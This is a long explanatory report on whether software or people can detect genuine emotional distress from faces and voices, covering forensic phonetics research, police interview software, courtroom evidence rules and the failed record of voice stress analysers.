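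Evidence from other cultures was thin when Barrett and colleagues published their review. They could not find any study that had measured the spontaneous facial movements of people in small, remote societies during emotional events. Researchers had mostly asked such people what they saw in photographs of faces. The wide-eyed, gasping face that Western psychologists call fear looked threatening to Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, based on two studies in northern Tanzania, also found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in faces.

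Validity has been a particular problem in research on distress. In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave babies a cookie and then took it away. The babies appeared to scowl, and the researchers concluded that they were angry. Members of the team later decided that these facial movements went with unpleasantness and distress in general. In another study, researchers saw 20-week-old fetuses knit their brows on ultrasound and described this as an expression of distress. But the facial movement was the only evidence of distress. The scans were brief and didn't disturb the fetuses, the mothers were resting, and the fetuses also made smiling movements.

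Researchers have also studied distress far less than the six classic emotions. A database search that Barrett and colleagues cite found more than 700 entries on facial expressions of those six, while a similar search for seven other emotions, including distress, shame and guilt, found fewer than 70. Barrett and colleagues think their conclusions also apply to the less-studied emotions, because that research uses the same methods. That seems reasonable, but it means that claims that faces do or don't show distress rest partly on research about anger and happiness.

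### The voice

The effect of arousal on the voice is easier to explain than the effect of emotion on the face. Arousal, or being physically worked up, tends to tighten muscles, including those in the larynx, and to make breathing more forceful. Tighter vocal folds vibrate faster, which raises the pitch, and higher air pressure from the lungs makes the voice louder. Many people also talk faster.

But fear, anger and delight can all raise arousal, so people who are terrified, furious or delighted may all sound similarly high, loud and fast. Other kinds of distress lower arousal, and someone who is hopeless or exhausted may speak quietly and slowly, with little change of pitch. TRIDENT, the proposed emergency-call system, would probably give this person a low score.

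Many things besides emotion change the voice as well:

| Change in the voice | Emotions that can cause it | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Higher and louder | Fear, anger, delight | Background noise, physical effort, talking to someone far away |
| Quieter and flatter | Sadness, hopelessness | Tiredness, Parkinson's disease, not wanting others to overhear |
| Rougher or less steady | Fear, crying | A cold, old age, a poor recording |

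Background noise makes people raise their voices without meaning to, which is called the Lombard effect, and makes pitch and jitter harder for software to measure. A traditional phone line carries only frequencies between roughly 300 and 3,400 hertz. Most adults speak at a fundamental frequency well below 300 hertz, so the software has to work out the pitch from the higher frequencies that get through.

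A detector could still be useful if each emotion changed the body in its own way, since those changes might affect the voice. Barrett and colleagues found no such distinct changes in the research on heart rate, blood pressure and sweating, which includes analyses pooling hundreds of experiments. In anger, for example, blood pressure may rise, fall or stay the same. Individual studies often find patterns that distinguish emotions, but the patterns differ between studies, even when researchers use the same methods. In the essay *Darwin Was Wrong*, Barrett writes that the voice varies as much as the face does.

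Some studies report that people around the world recognise emotions from the voice. Participants typically hear a sound, such as a laugh or scream, and pick the emotion or story that fits it from a short list. Barrett describes an experiment that tested whether this method itself produces the agreement. The researchers made up new vocal sounds and paired them with emotions for which the participants had no word. Participants in the United States and China and among the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania, all chose the sound the researchers had paired with the emotion more often than chance. They did about as well as people in earlier studies did with supposedly universal sounds. Participants probably worked out the expected answers as they went along.

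### Felt and perceived emotion

Defenders of emotion recognition can cite much higher figures than those for anger and scowling. One large analysis that Barrett cites found that people in Western countries chose the expected emotion for a face about 85% of the time, compared with 72% in countries less similar to the United States, such as Japan and Ethiopia.

These figures measure perceived emotion, which is what an observer thinks somebody feels, not felt emotion, which is what the person actually feels. In nearly all of the studies behind the 85%, observers chose from a short list of answers. The test material was usually photographs of people posing, who did not need to be feeling anything. Choosing from a list also makes agreement easier. In one experiment, American children learned to match a made-up expression with puffed-out cheeks to the made-up word "pax" about as consistently as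 they matched the classic expressions to their emotions.

The emotion others perceive can be completely different from the one a person feels. Barrett's favourite example is a photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams with her eyes squeezed shut and her mouth wide open. When the photograph is cropped to her face, she looks terrified, but she had just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

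Even acted expressions often do not show emotions reliably. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, participants clearly showed every target emotion when they worked from photographs of expressions, but only happiness and surprise when they acted out scenarios. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau and colleagues, 2021) examined photographs of 180 well-known actors playing more than 600 detailed scenes. The actors' faces varied widely within each of 13 emotions, and only fear, happiness and surprise had expressions that were even moderately reliable and specific.

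A model trained on observers' labels learns perceived emotion. If observers share a stereotype of what distress looks like, the model will learn that stereotype and agree well with new observers who share it. It could then flag a woman who sobs and miss one who has gone numb, without lowering its accuracy score. Perceived emotion is the right thing to measure for some purposes. A call centre, for example, may want to know whether an agent sounds angry to customers, regardless of how the agent feels. But a company that claims to find distressed staff is making a claim about felt emotion. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, note that the developers of several recognition tools have taken the link between face and feeling for granted.

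Felt emotion is hard to measure, which helps explain why so many researchers use observers. The usual method is to ask people what they feel. But some people have trouble putting their feelings into words, a condition called alexithymia, and others may not notice a feeling at the time. Someone talking to an employer or a police officer may also have reasons to lie. No bodily measure can consistently tell one emotion from another, so researchers have nothing firmer to check the answers against. Barrett and colleagues therefore say researchers should speak of "agreement" between a face and a report instead of "accuracy".

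van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025), in *Beyond right and wrong*, belong to neither camp and think the two sides are partly talking about different things. They use "emotion" for the body's response to an event and "feeling" for how the mind represents that response. Basic-emotion theorists mostly study the response, they argue, while Barrett's side mostly studies the feeling. Barrett and colleagues had published a critique of their earlier work, so the dispute continues.

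Software might pick up part of a bodily response, such as a tense voice, in someone who would not say they felt anything. But clinicians use "distress" to mean suffering, which is mostly a matter of feeling. A person's own account, though flawed, is therefore the closest thing there is to a ground truth for distress, and a detector should have to match it.

### Large studies, baselines and context

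Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues have run the largest studies on the other side of the dispute. Cowen, Keltner and two others replied to the 2019 review in the same journal, saying that most scientists still consider facial expressions meaningful, even if expressions don't match six emotions one to one. They proposed studying many more emotions and measuring the voice, head and body along with the face.

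In one such project, English speakers in India labelled the expressions in nearly 187,000 short YouTube clips. The researchers trained a model on the labels, applied it to more than six million videos from around the world, and found that particular expressions regularly occurred in particular kinds of situation. This is good evidence that facial movements aren't random, but as Barrett points out, nobody could check the labels against what the people in the videos felt. A scowl labelled as anger might have been concentration. The raters also saw the whole scene, not just the face, so their labels may partly reflect the situation.

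In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) recorded people by webcam as they watched short videos of things like births, accidents and practical jokes. The participants, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, then chose which of 34 emotions they had felt and rated the strength of each. The study collected 45,231 recordings for 2,185 videos. Human raters and a neural network described the expressions in each recording, and the researchers used these descriptions to predict how each video made people feel.

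When the researchers averaged everyone's expressions for a video, the predictions correlated with the average reported feeling at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, after a correction for the limited number of participants. With one person's recording, the correlations fell to 0.26 and 0.14. A film studio could therefore learn a lot about a trailer by filming a test audience, but the predictions would be much less accurate for a border guard or an employer judging one person.

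The 0.26 figure could underestimate what one face reveals, because the researchers compared each person's expression with the feelings that other viewers of the same video reported. A face may well match its owner's feelings better than a stranger's. The figure could also be too high for workplaces, because the instructions told participants to use their faces expressively so that others could understand their feelings. The researchers added this instruction after people in a pilot said they had been holding back, and employees who know that software is watching them might hold back too. Cowen was also working at Hume AI, which develops emotion-reading software.

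The study also shows that some differences between groups are easy to correct. Participants in Japan showed many emotions, such as joy and disgust, much less intensely than those in North America and Europe. A model trained in one country did worse in another, but improved dramatically once the researchers measured each expression against the average for its own country. A detector that used one cutoff for everyone would tend to miss distress in people from groups that show emotion less intensely.

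Comparing people with their own earlier recordings makes the same correction for individuals. This would help with the woman whose relaxed voice is naturally high, and Witkower and colleagues' point about studies of the same person in different states suggests that it might strengthen the link with feeling. But a baseline doesn't show why a voice or face changed, and if an employee was already distressed when the company recorded her baseline, the software will treat distress as normal for her. To show that the changes reflect distress, researchers would need to collect her own reports over the same period and check that her voice or face changes along with them.

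The remaining option is to give the software more context. Barrett and colleagues write that facial movements might become diagnostic of emotion if researchers measured them together with the situation, the culture and the person's history. A system whose input included the tennis court would be less likely to classify Williams's expression as terror.

Much of the research on context so far concerns what observers think a person feels. *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception* (Steward, Mewton and colleagues, 2025) pools studies of how observers combine a face with other visible cues, such as posture or surroundings. A model built on such work might reproduce the judgments of a sensible observer, including the mistaken ones.

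The face may also add little once the context is known. Le Mau and colleagues showed one group only the actors' photographs, gave another only the written scenes, and asked a third to judge the two together. Ratings of the written scenes predicted the combined judgements better than ratings of the faces did. SIGMA showed something similar with depression scores, where nearly all the useful information came from the words of the interview. If a system has a record that a dispatcher has just listened to a child die, video of her face adds little to the inference that she may be distressed.

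## Can anyone tell from a recording or interview whether distress is genuine?

Context makes a voice or face easier to interpret, but in a criminal case the context is often what the police are trying to establish. A recorded scream may be evidence of an attack, or it may be staged. According to Roberts, the possible hoaxes that police bring to forensic phoneticians include faked kidnappings and recordings in which someone who knew the microphone was on may have cried out after a blow to make the assault sound worse.

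To help police judge whether a speaker's distress is genuine, a detector would have to distinguish a distressed voice from one that someone is deliberately making sound distressed, not just from a calm one.

### Victims and actors

Roberts studied recordings of real attacks, which researchers rarely get. They came from concluded court cases in the archive of JP French Associates, a forensic speech laboratory. Six recordings had enough speech to measure. Five were emergency calls by people who had been stabbed, shot or threatened with a gun, and the sixth came from a recording device in a car where a passenger suddenly started shooting. The victims were three men and three women or girls, aged 15 to 47.

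The recordings contained between 8 and 36 seconds of usable distress from each of the six victims, less than two minutes in total. Calm speech was available for comparison from only two of them, both men. One had been chatting in the car before the shooting, and the other had given a police interview about an earlier matter, mostly answering "no comment".

Twelve professional actors then re-enacted the attacks, with two actors for each case. They worked from the real transcripts, with names and other identifying details changed, and did not hear the original recordings. Each actor also read a passage in a normal voice. Most performed the script once with little preparation, because directors often ask actors for extreme emotion at short notice, and again after rehearsal.

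Pitch rose sharply in both groups, by about 10 to 15 semitones for most speakers. A rise of 12 semitones doubles the frequency. The male actors normally spoke at about 90 to 130 hertz and typically averaged 200 to 300 hertz in distress. The man in the car averaged 659 hertz, and the 15-year-old girl reached 1,580 hertz in a scream. Both groups also spoke more slowly. The actors slowed from 5.1 syllables a second to 3.0 in their rehearsed performances, partly because a scream lasts about a second and counts as one syllable.

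These changes were statistically significant in the actors. Roberts did not test the victims' rise in pitch for significance, so the evidence here that real distress raises pitch comes from two men who also had calm recordings and from a comparison of the other victims with typical voices.

Average pitch, how much it rose and articulation rate (syllables per second, excluding pauses) did not differ significantly between the real victims and the actors playing them. The resonances that distinguish one vowel from another changed in distress, but the direction of the change varied from person to person. Some actors sounded more extreme than the victims, and three of the six actresses had a higher average pitch in distress than the real victim in their case.

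Roberts found a few differences after sorting the sounds into intelligible speech, screams and other vocalisations. Screams made up more of the victims' distress than of the actors', and the victims' pitch varied more while they screamed. These differences might be real clues, but they come from a handful of people and many statistical comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance. With only six victims, the tests could also have missed other differences. Other researchers have compared emotional speech from radio broadcasts with actors' versions and found differences in voice quality, which was not one of the four measures in the thesis.

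Rana and colleagues are more hopeful in their review of distress detection. They cite Roberts's 2011 conference talk, given the year before the thesis, as showing that intensity and formant bandwidth help to distinguish acted from genuine distress. Formants are the resonances of the mouth and throat, and their bandwidth is how wide a range of frequencies each one covers.

Roberts's thesis gives good reason to doubt the finding on intensity. A voice sounds quieter on a recording when the speaker is further from the microphone, and nobody knows how far the victims were from their phones, so Roberts warns against relying on their intensity readings. The actors recorded in a professional studio, so a difference between the groups could have come from the equipment. Roberts measured the frequencies of formants but not their bandwidth, so the thesis doesn't test the claim about bandwidth.

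Rana and colleagues also cite the thesis itself for its finding that sound measurements can detect distress in both victims and actors. They leave out its conclusion that the same measurements can't distinguish victims from actors, which is the finding that matters most to their proposal to use such software to help establish whether distress is authentic.

### How well people can tell

Listeners might still hear something that the measurements missed. Roberts played 39 short extracts to 20 lay people, 14 police call takers and 12 forensic practitioners, most of them experts in analysing recorded speech. Seventeen extracts came from victims and 22 from actors, and a third of them were screams. The actors' recordings had better sound quality, so Roberts first played them through old mobile phones to stop listeners from using that as a clue. Listeners heard each extract twice. They could answer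 that the voice was definitely or probably a victim's, definitely or probably an actor's, or that they had reached no decision.

| Listeners | Right | Wrong | No decision | Right, leaving out "no decision" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 44% | 43% | 13% | 51% |
| Police call takers | 49% | 38% | 13% | 57% |
| Forensic practitioners | 47% | 27% | 26% | 63% |

When all answers were counted, the three groups were about equally accurate. The professionals did significantly better than lay people only after Roberts excluded the "no decision" answers. Much of the practitioners' higher score came from caution, since they declined to judge a quarter of the extracts, twice the share of the other groups. They also spent about 40 minutes on the test, while the others typically spent 25.

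A listener who answered "actor" every time would have been right about 56% of the time, because more of the extracts were acted than genuine. The call takers barely beat this. Individual scores ranged from 26%, for a forensic practitioner, to 68%, for a police call taker.

A court would want to know how much weight to give an expert who says that a recording is genuine. The breakdown of errors in the thesis allows a rough estimate. Forensic practitioners attributed about 43% of the real extracts to victims, but they also attributed about 29% of the acted ones to victims. Their saying "victim" was therefore about 1.5 times as likely when the distress was real as when it was acted:

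0.43 ÷ 0.29 ≈ 1.5

If a court initially thought a recording was equally likely to be real or fake, this opinion should raise the probability that it was real from 50% to about 60%. Lay people attributed about half of the real extracts and about half of the fake ones to victims, so their opinion should not change the probability.

Even this small advantage may not come entirely from skill at recognising distress. Some acted extracts had more echo than the real ones, and some had a soft ticking noise of unknown origin. Nearly all the actors spoke Standard Southern British English, while most victims had regional accents. When Roberts played the extracts to three people beforehand in random order, none mentioned accents, and only one, a trained phonetician, noticed the echo and attributed it to different locations. But forensic practitioners examine recordings for a living and could have noticed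 such differences in the main test.

Listeners mistook actors for victims more often than victims for actors. But two extracts from real attacks struck the early listeners as less natural, and people in the main test also took them for acting. Roberts suggests that most of us learn what distress sounds like from film and television. If so, a person in real danger may sound fake to a juror because they don't sound like a character in a crime drama.

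Greater confidence did not mean greater accuracy either. Among lay people and police call takers, more confident listeners tended to be less accurate. The practitioners, the least confident group, showed no such pattern. An officer who is certain that a caller is faking may therefore be no more likely to be right than one who has doubts.

The consequences would be serious if call handlers acted on such judgments. In the listening test, police call takers labelled about half of the acted extracts as acted, but also about a third of the real ones. The Yorkshire Ambulance Service received more than 750,000 urgent and emergency calls in the year to March 2012, and 2,274 of them, about 3 in 1,000, were hoaxes. Call handlers who judged those calls at the same rates as in the test would doubt more than 200 genuine callers for every hoaxer they caught. Most emergency calls are nothing like the test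 recordings, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it shows why call handlers learn to treat every call as genuine. When they have doubts, they can ask more questions and listen for inconsistencies in the answers, which a phonetician with a finished recording cannot do.

### The phoneticians' code

The phoneticians' rule against such opinions is now clause 3.11 of the *Code of Practice* (2020) of the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics (IAFPA). Members must not attempt "psychological profiles or assessments of the truthfulness of speakers". The code uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so this rule is binding.

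The 2004 version, in force when Roberts wrote, also covered psychological states, which the present wording no longer mentions explicitly. A member could perhaps argue that "this voice shows signs of distress" is neither a profile nor an assessment of truthfulness. But "this distress is genuine" implies that the speaker is not pretending, so saying it would seem to break the clause.

Other clauses would also make a distress score hard to use. Members should be able to show that their methods are valid, and any test should use recordings like those in their casework. A system tested only on clinical interviews about depression would not meet this standard for a phone call made during a stabbing. Members should also consider how well their findings fit each competing hypothesis, and the thesis found that high pitch fits an acted attack about as well as a real one.

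Roberts concluded that the acoustic results justified the ban, but that the listening results left the ban open to debate. If someone had to judge whether distress was real, forensic practitioners might be the best choice, because they were wrong least often and were willing to reject unsuitable material. That is a reasonable argument for choosing a practitioner over a police officer, but a much weaker one for seeking such a judgment at all, since more than a third of the practitioners' definite answers were wrong.

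The code covers only IAFPA members who do forensic casework. It does not apply to a software company that sells the police a score for distress or sincerity, or to a detective who has taken a short course.

Forensic phoneticians now also have to consider whether a human produced the sound at all. The programme for IAFPA's July 2026 conference lists several talks on deepfakes, including methods for checking allegedly synthetic audio, but no title mentions distress (IAFPA, 2026). Proving that a recording contains no synthetic speech would rule out one kind of hoax, but the person recorded could still be acting.

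### Emotion software in police interviews

Some developers want software to help investigators judge suspects' feelings during an interview. *INTU-AI* (Garcia, Grilo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Windows program of that name for Portugal's military criminal police, the Polícia Judiciária Militar. The investigator gives it a recording of the interview and a scan of the interviewee's identity document. It transcribes and summarises the conversation and fills in the official report, work that investigators would otherwise do by hand.

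The program also divides the recording into ten-second windows and labels the main emotion in the face, voice and words of each. The labels are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, plus neutral for the words. The investigator receives a table of these labels and a copy of the video that displays them. Distress is not one of the labels, so the investigator would have to infer it from fear or sadness.

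Garcia and colleagues hope that comparing the three labels will reveal hidden feelings. A suspect who speaks calmly but looks frightened might be concealing something. The trouble is that three imperfect models will often disagree about somebody who is hiding nothing. Suppose each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. All three would then be right in only about a third of the windows:

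0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

The systems would almost never agree on the same wrong answer, so their labels would conflict in about two thirds of the windows. In a five-minute recording, that means an "inconsistency" in about 20 of the 30 windows. Even 70% accuracy is a generous assumption, because the winning system in the 2025 speech-emotion contest was wrong more often than right.

The published evaluation mostly measured whether investigators liked the program. Privacy rules kept the developers away from real interrogations, so they tried the program in training sessions in February and March 2025, with trainees playing both interviewer and interviewee. Twenty-three members of the force then filled in a questionnaire. All agreed that the program made writing reports more efficient. Fifteen agreed that the emotion tools were accurate, and the other eight neither agreed nor disagreed. In written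 answers, some doubted that the models were accurate enough for criminal investigations.

The questionnaire can't show whether the labels were accurate, because nobody recorded what the interviewees felt. Respondents could only say whether the labels seemed right to them, and research on perceived emotion gives little reason to treat those judgments as a test of accuracy.

The developers measured the accuracy of some parts of the system. The transcription had a word error rate of about 16% on 34 fake interrogations written by ChatGPT and turned into videos, and about 13% on scenes from ten episodes of a Portuguese courtroom drama. The best text-emotion model had an F1 score of 0.67 on sentences the developers had translated into Portuguese, while the same type of model reached 0.86 in English. They report no test of the face or voice model, either on interrogations or on Portuguese speakers.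 The voice model learned from English recordings, and Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that such models are less accurate on Portuguese.

The program also does not separate the speakers in the transcript its text model uses, so if an investigator says "you must have been terrified", the program may count those words as evidence of fear. The developers can fix this and plan to do so. They also want to train new models on labelled interrogations, but those labels would bring back the problem of ground truth.

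The program currently takes about 30 minutes to process a five-minute recording, so it can't guide an interview in progress. The head of the force's criminal department nevertheless praised its emotion readings for possibly opening "new lines of investigation". An emotion label proves nothing in itself, but an investigator who sees "fear" beside an answer may press harder on that subject, even though an innocent person may also be afraid of being accused.

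### Distress as a sign of truth

Even a perfect detector of genuine distress would not reveal who was telling the truth. A caller who has just killed his wife may be distraught. A woman reporting a real assault may be numb, or calm because she has told the story many times. Visible distress helps show that an account is true only if it is meaningfully more common among people giving true accounts than among people giving false ones.

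Jurors, like other people, tend to find a complainant more believable if she is visibly upset, which psychologists call the emotional victim effect. In a Norwegian experiment published in 2003, Geir Kaufmann and colleagues filmed an actress giving a rape complainant's statement with different emotions. Viewers found her most credible when she showed the despair they expected and less credible when she was neutral or seemed cheerful. Her demeanour affected their judgments much more than the content of her story did. Faye Nitschke and colleagues later pooled about 20 such studies, with roughly 3,000 participants, and found a small to moderate effect in the same direction.

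These experiments hold the facts constant and change only the emotion, so they are good evidence that demeanour itself influences people. They are a weaker guide to verdicts, because real jurors hear far more evidence and discuss it. Trained judges may be less influenced by demeanour, since Norwegian court judges who watched similar recordings did not rate the distressed complainant as more credible.

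Children are a particularly difficult case, because adults often expect an abused child to cry. Liat Sayfan and colleagues studied the emotions of 124 children as they disclosed maltreatment in interviews. Most showed little strong emotion, so a distress detector would find little distress in many of these interviews. If an investigator treated a low score as a reason for doubt, the software would reinforce the mistake adults already make of doubting children who don't cry.

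American police have gone further and used emergency calls to look for guilt. In 2009, Tracy Harpster, a deputy police chief in Ohio, and two colleagues published a study of 100 calls reporting homicides, half from innocent callers and half from guilty ones. They identified features more common among the guilty callers, such as giving irrelevant details, failing to ask for help for the victim and accepting too readily that the victim was dead. Harpster then taught police officers and prosecutors around the country to listen for these features.

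The study was exploratory. The researchers looked for differences in one set of calls, and such a search usually finds some that don't hold in other sets. FBI researchers tested many of the same features on other calls in 2020. The results were inconsistent, with some features pointing in the opposite direction, and the researchers warned against using them in real cases. In 2022 the news organisation ProPublica reported finding more than 100 cases in 26 US states in which police or prosecutors had used the method.

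Detectives need to know how often innocent people behave oddly when they call after finding a body, and a sample in which half the callers are killers gives a poor idea of that. Defenders of the method can still reasonably say that some guilty callers do behave oddly and that detectives should follow up anything strange. The features are also mostly about words, so even the limited evidence for them would not apply to software that scored the voice. Officials at checkpoints have made a related assumption, treating signs of stress as signs of lying.

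### Distress evidence in court

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a murder defendant wanted an expert to testify that a lie detector test based on blood pressure showed he was telling the truth. The appeals court refused because scientists in the field did not generally accept the method, and general acceptance became the main American test for new scientific evidence. Some states still use it. Federal courts and most states follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which makes general acceptance only one consideration. Judges also ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether standards control its use. The expert's opinion must also help to answer a question in the case.

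A score offered as proof that distress was genuine would do badly on almost all of these criteria for admitting evidence. Its developers would need an error rate for telling real distress from faked distress in recordings like the one before the court, and the nearest available figures are for human listeners who heard 39 extracts. The score would also do badly on general acceptance, because the main professional body for forensic phonetics forbids its members to give an opinion on whether distress is genuine.

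Even if detection became more accurate, courts would still be wary of experts who offer to judge a witness's sincerity, because that is the jury's job. In the English case *R v Turner* (1974), the Court of Appeal held that jurors do not need a psychiatrist to tell them how ordinary people react to the stresses of life. This assumes that jurors judge such things well, but in Roberts's test lay people did no better than chance. The experts were only somewhat better, so the result is a stronger reason to warn jurors about their own judgment than to give them an expert's. English judges can already tell juries that a witness's distress, or lack of it, is not a reliable sign of truthfulness.

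In Scotland, where prosecutors need corroboration, the High Court ruled in 2023 that other people's evidence of a complainer's distress soon after an alleged rape can corroborate her account. Such a witness can also say where she was, who was with her and what she said, and a lawyer can cross-examine them. A score from a recording of her voice would include none of these details and could not be cross-examined, though jurors might well find a number more impressive than a neighbour's description.

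Lie detection has the same accuracy problem. Garcia and colleagues cite the psychologists Tim Brennen and Svein Magnussen, who found that analysing what people say distinguishes lies from truth about 70% of the time. They compare this with 90 to 95% for proof beyond reasonable doubt. The comparison is loose, because courts can combine several weak pieces of evidence, none of which has to prove the case alone. But weak evidence is useful only if the jury knows how weak it is, and nobody has measured this for distress scores in criminal cases. Brennen and Magnussen think it is more reliable to check a person's statements against independent evidence.

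Voice experts have already run into trouble over who is screaming in a recording, a simpler question than whether the fear is real. At George Zimmerman's trial in Florida for killing Trayvon Martin, the two sides disagreed about whose screams were audible in the background of an emergency call. The prosecution's experts offered to help identify the screamer, but the defence's experts disputed that this was possible. The judge excluded the prosecution's experts.

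Phoneticians can still give courts useful evidence about distressed voices if they keep to what they can measure. At Oscar Pistorius's trial in South Africa, a neighbour said she had heard a woman screaming on the night he shot Reeva Steenkamp, and the defence argued that the screams were his. Roberts's listeners usually identified a speaker's sex correctly but mistook some high-pitched men for women. An expert could tell a court that men under attack have reached 968 hertz, far above the normal range of a woman's speaking voice, so a witness could mistake a man's scream for a woman's. This evidence would not establish who screamed or whether the distress was genuine.

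## What happened when signs of stress were used in security screening?

A border guard who treats a nervous traveller as a suspect is reasoning in several steps. Her voice or face has changed, so her body must be aroused. She must be aroused because she fears being caught, and if she fears being caught, she must be lying. If she is lying, she may be a threat. Each step has innocent alternatives:

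| Inference | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| Her voice or face has changed, so she is aroused | A cold, a noisy hall, a bad microphone, tiredness |
| She is aroused, so she fears being caught | A late connection, fear of flying, anger at being searched, bad news from home |
| She fears being caught, so she is lying | An honest person's fear that nobody will believe her |
| She is lying, so she is a threat | An affair, undeclared cash, an overstayed visa |

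The fear of not being believed is a particular problem because the screening itself can cause it. The Conversation's *Sounding like a liar doesn't make you a benefits cheat* gives the example of honest benefit claimants who are frightened of losing their money. Screening for stress can also miss dangerous people, such as an experienced smuggler who may feel no fear.

Police forces and governments have tried this reasoning on arrestees, benefit claimants and airline passengers, using voice analysis, facial analysis and trained human observers.

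### What voice stress analysers measure

Three retired US Army officers founded the company Dektor in 1970 and began selling the first voice stress analyser the following year. Their theory started from the fact that a muscle under tension trembles slightly, roughly 8 to 12 times a second. Vendors claimed that the muscles of the voice tremble too, and that a machine can detect how stress changes this "microtremor". The direction of the supposed change is unclear. *Investigation and Evaluation of Voice Stress Analysis Technology*, a US Air Force laboratory report by Haddad, Walter and colleagues (2001), describes the vibration as increasing under stress, but in an appendix the speech scientist John Hansen explains that a missing tremor is supposed to be the sign of stress.

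The machines appealed to police forces because they were cheap and quick. One vendor claimed that its machine allowed seven examinations a day, compared with two for the polygraph, required six days of training instead of eight weeks, and never gave inconclusive results. The vendor also said that drugs, illness and age did not affect the test, although fatigue, caffeine and alcohol withdrawal can all increase muscle tremor.

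In an early test for the US Army in 1973, Joseph Kubis of Fordham University had 174 people take part in a simulated theft as thieves, lookouts or innocent bystanders. Neither of two voice analysis systems could tell the roles apart, while the polygraph was right 76% of the time. Defenders of voice analysis objected that a game does not cause enough stress.

Haddad and colleagues tested two later products, the Diogenes Lantern and the Vericator. The maker of the most popular rival, the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA), declined to take part. The researchers fed the machines artificial signals that wavered at different speeds and by different amounts, as a trembling voice would. The output barely changed, so they concluded that neither product was measuring microtremors. They then worked out that the Lantern measured how abruptly the energy of the voice rose and fell. When they programmed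 this calculation themselves, their charts matched the Lantern's.

The Lantern could still be useful, since a tense speaker may well start and stop more abruptly. Hansen's appendix supports the idea that stress affects speech. Pitch alone distinguished stressed from neutral recordings with an error rate of 11.4%, at the threshold where false alarms and misses were equally likely. But some of the stressed recordings came from people riding roller coasters, and Hansen had no recordings of people lying under stress.

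The laboratory also tested both products on police recordings of two murder suspects. Both machines indicated stress in every answer where the researchers expected it. Both suspects had confessed and been convicted, so the test included no innocent suspects, who might have sounded just as stressed. Haddad and colleagues concluded that the machines recognised stress but that their ability to detect deception was "not proven".

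Two police investigators who tried the machines on real cases drew very different lessons. Michael Adsit estimated that Vericator results and confessions agreed about 97% of the time. The figure is hard to interpret because Adsit ran the test and then tried to get the confession, and an investigator who believes a suspect has failed may press harder. James Masucci, who used the Lantern, was also enthusiastic, but had seen several people fail on every question about a crime they turned out not to have committed, and advised never treating the machine as a lie detector.

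### Layered Voice Analysis and its critics

The Vericator was an earlier version of Layered Voice Analysis (LVA), a product of the Israeli company Nemesysco. Nemesysco says that LVA detects a range of emotional and mental states and does not rely on microtremors. *Lie Detector Charlatans* (Schneier, 2009) quotes a linguist who recalled marketing that suggested a 98% success rate at detecting airline passengers' evil intent.

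Two Swedish phoneticians tried to work out from its patent how LVA operates. The method counts two kinds of feature in the digital recording. A "thorn" is a point higher or lower than both its neighbours, and a "plateau" is a stretch where neighbouring points are almost level. These counts depend partly on how loud the recording is and how coarsely the software digitises it. The Air Force laboratory had seen something similar when the Vericator classed a distorted recording as true on one run and false on another.

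In *Charlatanry in forensic speech science*, Eriksson and Lacerda (2007) found no scientific support for the method and called its use charlatanry. Nemesysco complained to the publisher, Equinox, and reportedly demanded that it withdraw the article (The Local, 2009). Equinox removed the electronic version in December 2008. Its notice repeated the company's complaint that the article was defamatory and inaccurate, but Equinox itself accepted only that nobody had invited Nemesysco to comment before publication. Equinox also agreed to print a letter from the company.

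The withdrawal is therefore not evidence that the critique was wrong. Lacerda later repeated the critique in *A critical phonetic perspective on truth verification by advanced voice analysis technology*, describing the analysis as crude and arbitrary. In the month the article disappeared from the publisher's website, the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced plans to use the technology on benefit claimants.

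Some researchers have got better results from LVA's raw measurements. Elkins, at the University of Arizona, found that the built-in lie classifier did no better than chance, but that three of the measurements differed between lies and truthful answers. Those differences could be due to chance. In a 2003 study for the US Department of Defense, the best-fitting formula for scripted questions used eight of the Vericator's nine measurements, and the one for more natural questioning used four. The researchers warned that they had not tested either formula on new data.

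### A test in a jail

Vendors had long argued that laboratory lies were a poor test of their tools because the volunteers had nothing to lose. Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues (2007) therefore tested LVA and CVSA on men who had been in the Oklahoma County jail for less than a day. The US Justice Department paid for the study, *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting*.

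The team interviewed 319 arrestees about marijuana use in the past 30 days and about cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine and PCP use in the past three days. Each man then gave a urine sample to show whether his answers were true, which is a much better check than an observer's opinion or a confession. Officials from both companies approved the questions, and the companies' own certified examiners read the results alongside the researchers.

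| | Lies flagged (sensitivity) | Truthful answers flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| LVA | 21% | 5% |
| CVSA | 8% | 10% |
| Average reported for both | 15% | 8.5% |

These figures come from the National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008), an article by one of the researchers, which put overall accuracy at about 50%, the same as chance. CVSA flagged truthful answers slightly more often than lies. LVA appeared to do better than chance, flagging lies about four times as often as truthful answers, but it still missed four lies in five. The comparison also rests on few liars, since only 14% of the men lied, or about 45 people split between the two products. Novices and experts also read the output differently, with correlations between their readings ranging from 0.11 to 0.52, depending on the drug.

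The men were talking to researchers, so they had less to fear than a suspect facing a detective. This limits the study, but it doesn't give officers a reason to trust a device whose makers have no comparable field test showing that it works.

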